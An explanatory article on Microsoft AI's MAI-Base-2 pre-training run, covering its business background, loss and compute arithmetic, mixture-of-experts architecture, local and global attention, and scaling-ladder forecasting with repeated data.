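# Microsoft AI's frontier pre-training effort and the MAI-Base-2 model

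## Pre-training, and what Microsoft announced

MAI-Base-2 is a large language model from Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman's division of Microsoft. Microsoft AI (2026) presented it on 15 October 2026 in a technical post, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for any one piece of text, and the training took 38 days in August and September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. At the time of the post, Microsoft had finished only pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a language model. The company plans to build its next generation of models on MAI-Base-2.

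Microsoft reported that MAI-Base-2 was better at predicting test text kept out of its training data than every open-weight model the company tried, including models from the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiMo families. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.) Microsoft also calculated that MAI-Base-2 needed between 4.2 and 12.3 times less computation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach comparable results. Both claims rest on Microsoft's own measurements.

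### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. MAI-Base-1, the predecessor of MAI-Base-2, had a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, according to its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The team took that vocabulary from OpenAI because it fitted the tools Microsoft already had, although tokenizers trained in-house had done somewhat better.

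Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text doesn't need human labels because it already contains the correct next token. The task is hard because the model needs a fact to continue "The capital of Australia is" and some grasp of what a computer program does to continue one that is half-written.

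The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln p

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At a probability of 0.9 the loss drops to 0.11, and at 0.1 it rises to 2.30. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 200,019 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 12.2 on every token. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, so a model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in a three-token text would have a loss of 1.03, mostly from the third token. Researchers also call this average the negative log-likelihood or the log-perplexity.

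Small differences in loss between good models are easy to underrate. If one model's loss is 0.1 lower than another's, the probability it assigns to the correct token is about a tenth higher, in the geometric average. Over a passage of 100 tokens these advantages multiply, and the better model assigns the true passage a probability about 22,000 times higher than the worse one.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, which limits its use for comparing models. A model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. This did not matter in Microsoft AI's own experiments on MAI-Base-1, because all the models used the same tokenizer. Comparisons with other companies' models need a common unit, usually bits per byte. Dividing the loss by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits, and dividing the result by the average number of bytes per token gives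 bits per byte. A loss of 2.0 on tokens that average four bytes is about 0.72 bits per byte.

The text for such a test must also be new to the model. A model with trillions of parameters can memorise a good deal, so a low loss on a page from its training data may reflect only recall. Developers therefore use held-out sets, which are texts they keep out of training. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI assembled nearly 40 private held-out sets, some from code inside the company and some from worked solutions that it paid outside experts to write. The team preferred them to the familiar public exams partly because answers to those exams circulate on the web, above all on GitHub, and so end up in training data. Another reason was that scoring a finished text by its loss takes far less computation than having a model write out an answer, and needs no second model to judge it.

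### What training costs

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. In an ordinary, dense network, every token passes through all of them. MAI-Base-2 is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. This gives the model two sizes. All 2.8 trillion parameters must be held in memory, but only 80 billion of them, about one in 35, are used to process a given token.

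Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple rule gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOPs, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four operations, twice as many as the forward pass, because it needs one calculation for the parameters and another for the signals that pass between layers.

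The rule is an approximation. It leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and that part grows with the length of the text. Nor does it tell anyone how long a run will take, since chips never reach their advertised speed in practice. But it is good enough to compare models. MAI-Base-1 had 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase, which gives

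6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

For MAI-Base-2, the rule gives 480 billion FLOPs per token, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs per trillion tokens, about 2.3 times as many as for its predecessor. Using the full 2.8 trillion parameters in the formula would overstate the compute 35-fold.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The formula does not determine how low the loss will be. Two teams can use the same compute, C, and reach very different losses because one had cleaner data, a better network or a better method of adjusting the parameters. Microsoft's efficiency claims are about this difference. Microsoft AI defines the efficiency gain of a new recipe as the compute that a reference recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute that the new one used. A gain of 1.3 means that the reference recipe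 would have needed 30 percent more compute.

Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft used part of its efficiency gains to make MAI-Base-2 a larger model, instead of taking them all as savings.

### A base model and a finished assistant

Pre-training produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. In its account of MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI writes that the early stages of training give the model broad knowledge and predictive skill, but do not determine how it should behave, how it should work through a long task, or how much computation it should use on an answer.

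Those things come from post-training. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to turn MAI-Base-1 into the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. This taught it to reason step by step, use tools, and decline some requests. The low loss that Microsoft reports for MAI-Base-2 is therefore good evidence about the base model but much weaker evidence about any product built from it. A better base usually helps, but users only get the post-trained model, and post-training can go well or badly.

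### How Microsoft came to train its own models

For years Microsoft had little reason to pre-train frontier models itself. It had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, and exclusive rights to OpenAI's models gave its cloud business an early lead, according to Semafor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, who had helped start DeepMind in 2010 and later founded Inflection, along with a group of Inflection's researchers. The Information then reported that Microsoft was preparing a model called MAI-1 with roughly 500 billion parameters, far bigger than the open-source models it had trained before.

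Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, and capped the computation it could put into a model, according to Goldman and Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Fortune. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the bar on AGI was to last until 2030.

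The old terms cannot have ruled out large models altogether, because Microsoft released one, MAI-1-preview, on 28 August 2025, while they were in force. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* described it as the first general-purpose model the division had trained from start to finish, a mixture of experts trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That was modest for the time. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* compared it with xAI's Grok, which had used more than 100,000 such chips.

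Two months later, an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October lifted the restriction, so the company may pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A compute threshold remained for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's intellectual property, but the company described it as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the day. Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and rights to its models through 2032. The Decoder reported a further revision in 2026 that made the licence non-exclusive. Microsoft now competes with a company that it partly owns and whose models it still sells.

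On 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement, Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team with Karén Simonyan, who had also come from Inflection, as chief scientist. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to self-sufficiency. By the following spring he had set a goal for text, image and audio models: "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art," he said in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

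MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026. The base model had about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and Microsoft trained it on about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Suleyman estimated at the time that Microsoft had caught up with the state of the art of a few months earlier, which meant it was still behind.

Money is a large part of the motive. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* points out that Microsoft pays other developers for models it builds into its products, and that in-house replacements would protect its margins. The payments in the headline are those to Anthropic. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft could become the cheapest supplier at the frontier by designing its models and chips for each other. He has also cited independence as a reason. In an interview quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*,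 he said that Microsoft has to be "truly self-sufficient in AI", though its partnership with OpenAI would continue.

A major reason to put so much effort into pre-training is that Suleyman refuses to let the company use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a quick way to catch up, since the stronger model's developer has already done the hard part. Without it, a developer has to get the same abilities from human-written text and its own reinforcement learning, and has no easy way to make up for a weak base model. In his June keynote, printed as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman presented the refusal as a selling point, because customers can trust where the model's data came from. He also said that the compute behind frontier models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years and would grow another thousand-fold in the next few.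 If he is right about that growth, a training recipe that gets more out of each operation will become more valuable every year.

On the day of the October post, Suleyman told a staff meeting that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting.

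### What Microsoft credits for the result

Microsoft singles out scientific scaling, the joint design of model and infrastructure, and the scaling of data as especially important to the run, according to *微软完成 SOTA 基模 MAI-Base-2 预训练，性能强于所有参测开源权重模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Scientific scaling means making design decisions by experiment. Training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model twice to compare two designs is too expensive, so the team tests each change on a series of small models and extrapolates the results to larger ones. The team uses a series rather than a single small model because, as Microsoft AI found with the earlier model, improvements that look good at small scale often shrink as compute grows.

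The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training FLOPs but leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from one another, so a network that needs few FLOPs can still train slowly. Microsoft AI therefore designed the network and the software that runs it together, considering training time on the cluster as well as the FLOP count.

D in the formula stands for data, but more tokens help only if they contain something new. Duplicated pages raise the cost of training and teach the model little. In its work on MAI-Base-1, the team found that repetition hurts larger models more, because they learn everything new in a collection of text sooner.

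## How the MAI-Base-2 network is built

MAI-Base-2 is a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the network compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities of coming next.

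In a mixture of experts, the experts replace the feed-forward network in some or all of the layers. Microsoft has described MAI-Base-1 down to the width of each matrix but has released much less about MAI-Base-2, so MAI-Base-1 is the better example of how the parts work.

### One token in an expert layer

A token reaches an expert layer of MAI-Base-1 as a vector of 6,656 numbers. The layer contains 512 experts, each a small feed-forward network. Microsoft AI's technical report describes the following steps:

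1. A router multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores. A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights.
3. A matrix shared by all the experts compresses the vector from 6,656 numbers to 3,072, and the layer sends a copy to each selected expert.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's weight and adds up the results. A second matrix expands the sum back to 6,656 numbers.

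In symbols, with x for the incoming vector, D and U for the compressing and expanding matrices, Eᵢ for expert i and gᵢ for its weight, the output is

y = U × Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(Dx),

where the sum runs over the eight selected experts only.

Suppose a smaller layer has four experts and uses two, and the router's scores are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The layer uses the first two experts because their scores are highest. Softmax over those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the first expert contributes almost three times as much as the second. Some models apply softmax to all the scores before dropping the lower ones, which changes the weights but not the choice of experts. The router's parameters are trained together with the experts, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

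Using many small experts instead of a few large ones gives the network more combinations to choose from. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a design that splits 32 experts into 128 smaller ones and selects eight instead of two for each token. The number of active parameters stays about the same, but each token gets a more specific set of experts. There are 496 ways to choose two experts from 32 and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight from 128. MAI-Base-1 chooses eight from 512, which allows about 10¹⁷ combinations.

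The compression in step 3 reduces the data sent between chips. A model this large does not fit on one chip, so its experts are spread across many. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, calculates that training a 535-billion-parameter model with a standard optimizer takes almost 8 tebibytes of memory for the parameters and the values that go with them, over 40 times what one Nvidia B200 chip holds. Each token's vector therefore has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. In MAI-Base-1, eight compressed copies of the vector contain 24,576 numbers, compared with 53,248 without compression. The drawback is that the experts work from a reduced version of the vector, although the router still chooses experts using the full one.

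If the router favours a few experts, the others learn little, and the chips that hold the popular ones delay all the rest. Developers discourage this by adding to the training loss a penalty for uneven use. Microsoft AI found that the exact form of the penalty mattered much less than how usage was counted. The penalty worked well when the team counted usage over the whole batch of text across all the chips, rather than over each chip's portion.

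Some developers also cap the number of tokens an expert can accept at once, and tokens over the cap skip that expert. Wojdyla's team, which trained the open model Marin, dropped 3.4 percent of its token-to-expert assignments this way. Microsoft AI built MAI-Base-1 to drop none, partly because even a low drop rate could change the results of its balancing experiments. This requires software that can handle messages of varying size and limit memory use when the load is uneven.

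A shared expert processes every token without routing, and the layer adds its output to those of the selected experts. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, traces the idea to DeepSpeed-MoE in 2022 and DeepSeek's work in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 uses nine experts per token, one shared and eight selected from 256. The shared expert can learn patterns useful for nearly all tokens, such as common grammar, so that the other experts don't each have to learn them. But it uses computation on every token, even when a ninth selected expert would have been more useful. MAI-Base-1 has no shared expert.

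### The layout of MAI-Base-1

MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers. Their feed-forward parts alternate between a small dense network, which every token uses in full, and a set of 512 experts. The first is dense, so there are 39 of each. From the published dimensions one can work out where the parameters are:

| Part of MAI-Base-1 | All parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 942.2 | 14.7 |
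| Attention | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Dense feed-forward networks | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Compressing and expanding matrices | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Token vectors | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 962 | 34.7 |

The totals match the ones Microsoft AI reports. The experts contain 98 percent of the parameters but account for only about 42 percent of the computation on a given token. Adding more experts makes the network larger with almost no extra arithmetic per token, as long as the router still selects eight, but each expert then trains on fewer tokens. If tokens are spread evenly, each expert in MAI-Base-1 processes one in 64, or about 470 billion of the 30 trillion in the main training phase.

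Microsoft AI chose some of the dimensions to suit its software and hardware. The team's usual proportions would have given the compressed vector 3,328 numbers, but the communication software needed a multiple of 512, so the team reduced the vector to 3,072. *LLM Infra 设计谱系* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the design, argues that few of the components are new and that the design's value is in how Microsoft AI combined them to relieve particular bottlenecks.

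### Local and global attention

Attention works by lookup. For each token, the network computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights, and uses those weights to add up the earlier tokens' values. For example, a pronoun's query might match the key of the name it refers to. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. MAI-Base-1 has 80 query heads per layer but only eight key-value heads, so ten query heads share each set of keys and values.

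The sharing saves memory by shrinking the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step as it generates text. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up much of the memory needed to run the model.

To limit the cache further, MAI-Base-1 uses two kinds of attention layer. In a local layer, also called a sliding-window layer, a token can attend only to a window of 512 tokens. In a global layer, it can attend all the way back to the beginning. Five local layers come before each global one, making 65 local and 13 global layers. At the model's maximum length of 256K (262,144) tokens, the last token is compared with 512 times as many keys in a global layer as in a local one. The pattern reduces the cache to about a sixth of what 78 global layers would need. If each number takes two bytes, that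 is a reduction from 84 gigabytes to 14. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) gives a similar figure, about a seventh. The Pro model in that series has 60 local layers and 10 global ones.

The drawback is that a local layer can't reach distant information directly, so it has to come through a global layer or in short hops through several local ones. The two kinds of layer also handle word order differently. Local layers mark each token's position by rotating its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. Global layers have no position marking, because leaving it out performed about as well in the team's tests and ran more efficiently.

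### What changed in MAI-Base-2

The largest reported change is that MAI-Base-2 has experts in every layer. Microsoft AI had tested that layout for MAI-Base-1 and rejected it. The test compared it with the alternating layout, which served as the baseline, in small models with 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. The ratio of total to active parameters was kept about equal. An efficiency gain above 1 meant that having experts in every layer was better.

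| Experts in every layer | Gain, counted in FLOPs | Gain, counted in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 selected from 384 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 7 selected and 1 shared, from 384 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

With a shared expert, the every-layer network needed slightly less arithmetic to reach the same loss, but it took about 22 percent longer (a gain of 0.82). Each expert layer has to send tokens to the experts and collect the results, so putting experts in every layer doubles the number of these exchanges. The slowdown depended on the speed of the hardware and software, and Microsoft has since reduced it. Le Monde Informatique reports that the expert layers now use 35 percent of the chips' computing capacity, up from 24 percent, and that this allowed the company to use experts in every layer.

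The test also helps explain a second change, the addition of a shared expert. In the every-layer layout, a shared expert raised the gain from 0.94 to 1.03, with the biggest improvement on mathematics, from 0.94 to 1.06. In the alternating layout it made little or no difference, probably because every token passes through the dense layers, which already did the shared expert's job until Microsoft removed them. The test only covered models far smaller than MAI-Base-2, though, and a gain of 3 percent could easily shrink or grow at MAI-Base-2's size.

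Microsoft also reports more key-value heads in the sliding-window (local) layers. Fewer query heads then share each set of keys and values, so the heads can pick out more varied information from the recent text. Adding key-value heads to these layers takes little memory because their cache stops growing once the text fills the window. If MAI-Base-1 had 16 key-value heads instead of eight in its local layers, the cache for a text of maximum length would grow by about 0.14 gigabytes, or 1 percent. The same change in the global layers would add 14 gigabytes. Extra heads also need extra parameters, about 0.9 billion in this example, all of which are active for every token.

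The last reported change is that images are included from the start of pre-training. A common method is to cut a picture into small squares and convert each into a vector the same width as a text token's, which then passes through the same layers as text. Many developers add image input to a finished text model, whose experts have already specialised on text alone. Including images from the start lets the router and experts adapt to both text and images, but it uses computation that could have gone to text.

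### The shape compared with other models

MAI-Base-2 is sparser than MAI-Base-1. It uses 2.9 percent of its parameters (80 ÷ 2,800) for each token, compared with 3.6 percent for MAI-Base-1.

Microsoft AI had evidence that greater sparsity would help. It had trained series of small models with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts per expert layer, always selecting eight. At the largest size tested, the model with 512 experts was about 1.19 times as efficient as the one with 256, and the model with 1,024 was about 1.35 times as efficient. Code improved more than average. Multilingual text improved much less, with a gain of only 1.13 times even at 1,024 experts. These gains count FLOPs but not the extra memory and communication that more experts require. Microsoft AI chose 512 experts for MAI-Base-1 as a compromise.

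The closest open-weight model in size is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Like MAI-Base-2, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it uses 104 billion per token, according to Raschka's table of model architectures. MAI-Base-2 therefore does about 23 percent less arithmetic per token, by the rule of six operations per active parameter. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) traces how mixture-of-experts models went from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900.

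Open Athena's Marin is smaller but has more in common with Microsoft's design. It finished pre-training in November 2026 with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists eight selected experts out of 384, two shared experts, and the same twofold compression that Microsoft AI used as its standard for MAI-Base-1. Marin also has more key-value heads in its local layers, where four query heads share each set of keys and values, than in its global layers, where eight do.

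| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 962 | 34.7 | 3.6% | 5 local layers to 1 global |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2,800 | 80 | 2.9% | includes sliding-window layers |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 3 Kimi Delta Attention layers to 1 full |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 | 23 | 4.3% | 3 local layers to 1 global |

All four models reduce the memory that some or most of their attention layers need for long texts. Unlike the other three, Kimi K3 does this with Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the layer updates at each token. The summary can carry information from far back in the text, but only as much as fits, whereas a sliding window keeps recent tokens exactly and drops the rest.

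At one byte per parameter, the weights of MAI-Base-2 and Kimi K3 each take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. That matters a great deal to anyone hoping to run such a model on a few machines, but less to a company with large clusters and enough user requests to keep all the experts in use.

Microsoft does not appear to have published the full dimensions of MAI-Base-2. The missing details include the number and width of the layers, the number of experts and how many the router selects, the size of the compressed vector, and the ratio of local to global attention. Without them, outsiders cannot tell where the extra sparsity comes from. The model could be sparser without having more experts per layer. If MAI-Base-1 had its 512 experts in all 78 layers instead of every second one, it would have about 1,900 billion parameters, of which 46 billion, or 2.4 percent, would be active. That is a lower share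 than MAI-Base-2's.

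## How small training runs predict the large one

Microsoft AI's experiments on small models can mislead because a gain may shrink as compute grows, and the better choice for small models is sometimes the worse one for a large model. The team found such a reversal in one expensive case.

The team therefore tests a change at several sizes and looks at the trend. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report describes the method in full for MAI-Base-1, so the details here are about that model unless MAI-Base-2 is mentioned.

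### The scaling ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size, all built by one rule. Each size is a rung. On Microsoft AI's ladder, the only free choice is the number of layers. It has to be a multiple of six, so that the last attention layer is a global one. Everything else follows:

- The token vector has 256/3 numbers for every layer, which gives 1,024 numbers at 12 layers and 6,656 at 78.
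- The number of query heads is roughly equal to the number of layers, while the number of key-value heads stays at eight.
- Each dense feed-forward network expands the vector by a factor of two.
- Each expert layer halves the vector before sending it to the experts, and each expert expands this compressed version threefold.
- Every expert layer has 512 experts and selects eight.

Fixed proportions make models of different sizes comparable. If the small models were also proportionally narrower or had fewer experts, nobody could tell whether a difference in loss came from size or shape.

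| Layers | Width of token vector | Active parameters (billions) | All parameters (billions) | Compute, as a share of MAI-Base-1's main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 0.365 | 3.9 | 0.001% |
| 18 | 1,536 | 0.76 | 13 | 0.006% |
| 24 | 2,048 | 1.5 | 30 | 0.02% |
| 30 | 2,560 | 2.6 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 36 | 3,072 | 4.0 | 100 | 0.15% |
| 42 | 3,584 | 6.1 | 159 | 0.36% |
| 66 | 5,632 | 21.7 | 615 | 4.5% |
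| 78 | 6,656 | 35.6 | 1,015 | 12% |

The last column shows the training compute given by the rule C ≈ 6ND at 100 tokens per active parameter. All the rungs in a test use the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, so a model twice as large also trains on twice as much text and takes four times as much compute. As a result, testing a change on the four smallest rungs takes less than a thousandth of the compute of MAI-Base-1's main run.

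A test goes as follows:

1. The team trains the current recipe, the baseline, on several rungs and measures each model's loss on the held-out sets.
2. It fits a curve through these results, with compute on one axis and loss on the other.
3. It trains the changed recipe on the same rungs.
4. For each changed model, it reads off the curve how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.
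5. If the advantage persists as the models grow, the change becomes part of the baseline, and the next test starts from there.

The team ran most of its tests of network design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, near the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. MAI-Base-1's main run used about 865, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once people are using it. The tests could therefore miss problems that appear only at higher ratios. Dial reports that when the Marin team left out a penalty on large output scores, the loss diverged in models trained on far more tokens than is usual for their size.

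### Efficiency gain

The curve in step 2 has the form

loss = f(C) = A × C^(−α) + E.

C is the compute used for training, usually measured in FLOPs. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove, since even a perfect model could not be certain which name a novelist will give a new character. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. A sets the size of this part, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

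Suppose a changed recipe reaches a loss of ℓ using compute C′. Its efficiency gain is

EG = f⁻¹(ℓ) ÷ C′,

where f⁻¹(ℓ) is the compute at which the baseline curve reaches the loss ℓ. Rearranging the first formula gives

f⁻¹(ℓ) = (A ÷ (ℓ − E))^(1/α).

In an invented example, α is 0.05, E is zero, and the baseline reaches a loss of 2.00 with 10²² FLOPs. A changed recipe reaches 1.98 with the same compute, which is 1 percent lower. The ratio of the two losses is 1.0101, and raising it to the power 1/0.05, or 20, gives 1.22, so the baseline would need 22 percent more compute to match the new recipe. A small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute because loss falls slowly on this curve, by only 11 percent for ten times the compute.

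The efficiency gain is larger if some of the loss is irreducible. If E were 1.00 in the same example, the improvement of 0.02 would be 2 percent of the loss that compute can reduce, and the gain would be 1.50.

Small runs alone give a poor estimate of the irreducible loss, E. For example, two curves could both have a loss of 2.50 on the 12-layer rung and 2.05 on the 30-layer rung, one with an E of 0 and an exponent of 0.05, the other with an E of 1.00 and an exponent of 0.09. The curves differ by at most about 0.4 percent between those rungs, but by 1 percent at the 42-layer rung and 3.5 percent at the 66-layer rung. At the compute of MAI-Base-1's main run, the first curve predicts a loss of 1.42 and the second predicts 1.55. A forecast therefore needs some fairly large rungs as well as many small ones.

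Real loss curves also vary with the kind of text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by a company that builds coding agents, reports losses for a series of models on three kinds of held-out text. The last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 4 percent on private code, 6 percent on research papers and 9 percent on mathematics problems. At those rates, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 1.8 times the compute on code, 1.5 times on papers and 1.3 times on mathematics. The compute saving Magic claims over DeepSeek's V4 Pro model ranges from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. Efficiency figures therefore mean little unless the test set is known. Microsoft also gives its gains for MAI-Base-2 as ranges.

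C can also stand for training time. Microsoft AI usually prefers FLOPs because engineers have spent years speeding up established designs, so comparing training times would favour those designs over newer ones. It uses training time when it wants to know how a change would perform on its current hardware and software.

### Changes that passed and changes that failed

The increase from 256 to 512 experts passed. Its gain persisted as the models grew, and on the largest models tested it was above 1 in all five test categories, ranging from 1.09 on multilingual text to 1.21 on general knowledge.

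A slightly different slope would have led to another decision. Suppose a change has a gain of 1.30 on the 12-layer rung, the smallest, but an exponent of 0.049 instead of the baseline's 0.050. If neither curve has any irreducible loss, the gain falls to 1.20 on the 30-layer rung and to 1.04 at the compute of MAI-Base-1's main run, about 78,000 times that of the smallest rung. The change looks excellent on the smallest rung alone, but with four rungs the team can see the decline and work out that little of the gain will remain in the main run.

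Small gains are harder to judge because two training runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same loss. If the losses differed by 0.1 percent, the efficiency gain in the invented example would change by about 2 percent, almost enough to produce a gain of 1.03 by chance. *Predictable Scaling* (Zhong, 2026) compared forecast errors with this kind of noise for recommendation models, which rank items for users. Even the simplest method, using the small model's result directly, had an error no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The forecasts also ranked proposed changes correctly using 12 to 21 percent of the full compute. That is encouraging for small-scale testing, but Microsoft AI extrapolates much further.

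Training time alone can also rule out a change, as it did for putting experts in every layer of MAI-Base-1. Microsoft later adopted that layout for MAI-Base-2, so a rejection based on training time applies only to the software in use at the time.

The most instructive failure involved the choice of training data. Researchers had often assumed that if one mixture of training text beats another on small models, it will also win on large ones. If this assumption, known as rank invariance, held, they could choose data by testing only small models. While working on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI prepared two mixtures to find out how pre-training data affects later reinforcement learning. About half of the first was code, while the second had much more text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). On a held-out STEM test, models with 5 billion active parameters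 did better when trained on the STEM-heavy mixture, as the team expected.

The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens, and changed nothing else. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the two runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly as much as the main run of MAI-Base-1. The STEM-heavy model led on the STEM test early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead, so stopping the large runs early would have favoured the wrong mixture.

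The team traced the result to two sources of good STEM text that had many near-duplicates and covered a narrow range of material. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture, or about 2.4 trillion tokens, and 0.3 percent of the code-heavy one, or about 60 billion. The team suspects that the small models learned a lot from them, while the larger model soon ran out of new things to learn. It did not report a run without the two sources, which would have tested this directly.

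Afterwards Microsoft AI paid much more attention to how a mixture's advantage changes with scale. In the final check for MAI-Base-1, it retrained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times more compute, and the best one stayed the best. The full run was a much larger increase in compute, so the check could have missed a reversal at a larger scale.

### Repeated data on the small rungs

Ladders can also give wrong predictions because small models train on less text and so repeat less of it. MAI-Base-1 had about 300 billion tokens of distinct high-quality mathematics, and its main run went through them 5.3 times on average. The 12-layer model, trained with the same mixture and ratio of tokens to active parameters, would use about 316 billion tokens, including 17 billion of mathematics. Those 17 billion could be drawn from the full collection without repeating any text. The small model's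 loss would then measure the value of new mathematics text, although the final model mostly trains on mathematics it has already seen.

The forecast would overestimate the value of small, high-quality sources. A team searching for the best mixture would then give those sources more weight, so the final training run would repeat them even more often.

The size of this bias depends on how many times the data is repeated. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work showing that, for web text, the first few repeated passes are almost as good as new data, while later ones add little. The bias should therefore be slight for a source that the final model trains on twice and more serious for one it trains on many times.

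Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, give a formula that separates the effects. For a single model it is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes through them. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for training on few tokens. The last term represents overfitting, where a model learns its training text too specifically and does worse on new text. It grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct data. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero and the term vanishes, so researchers cannot estimate it from rungs that never repeat data, however many they run.

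The remedy is to shrink the collection along with the model. If the 12-layer model sees only about 3.2 billion distinct mathematics tokens, its 17 billion training tokens cover them 5.3 times, just as in the final run. Microsoft AI had already cut its sources this way when it tested data on the MAI-Base-1 ladder. On the MAI-Base-2 ladder, the small rungs repeat data as often as the final run does.

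Matching the number of passes removes most of the mismatch, but perhaps not all of it. When U shrinks in proportion to N, the overfitting term in the formula by Vegesna and colleagues stays the same on every rung only if γ equals 1. Otherwise it changes with model size. Even so, the small models then overfit somewhat, so the fitted curve can capture the trend.

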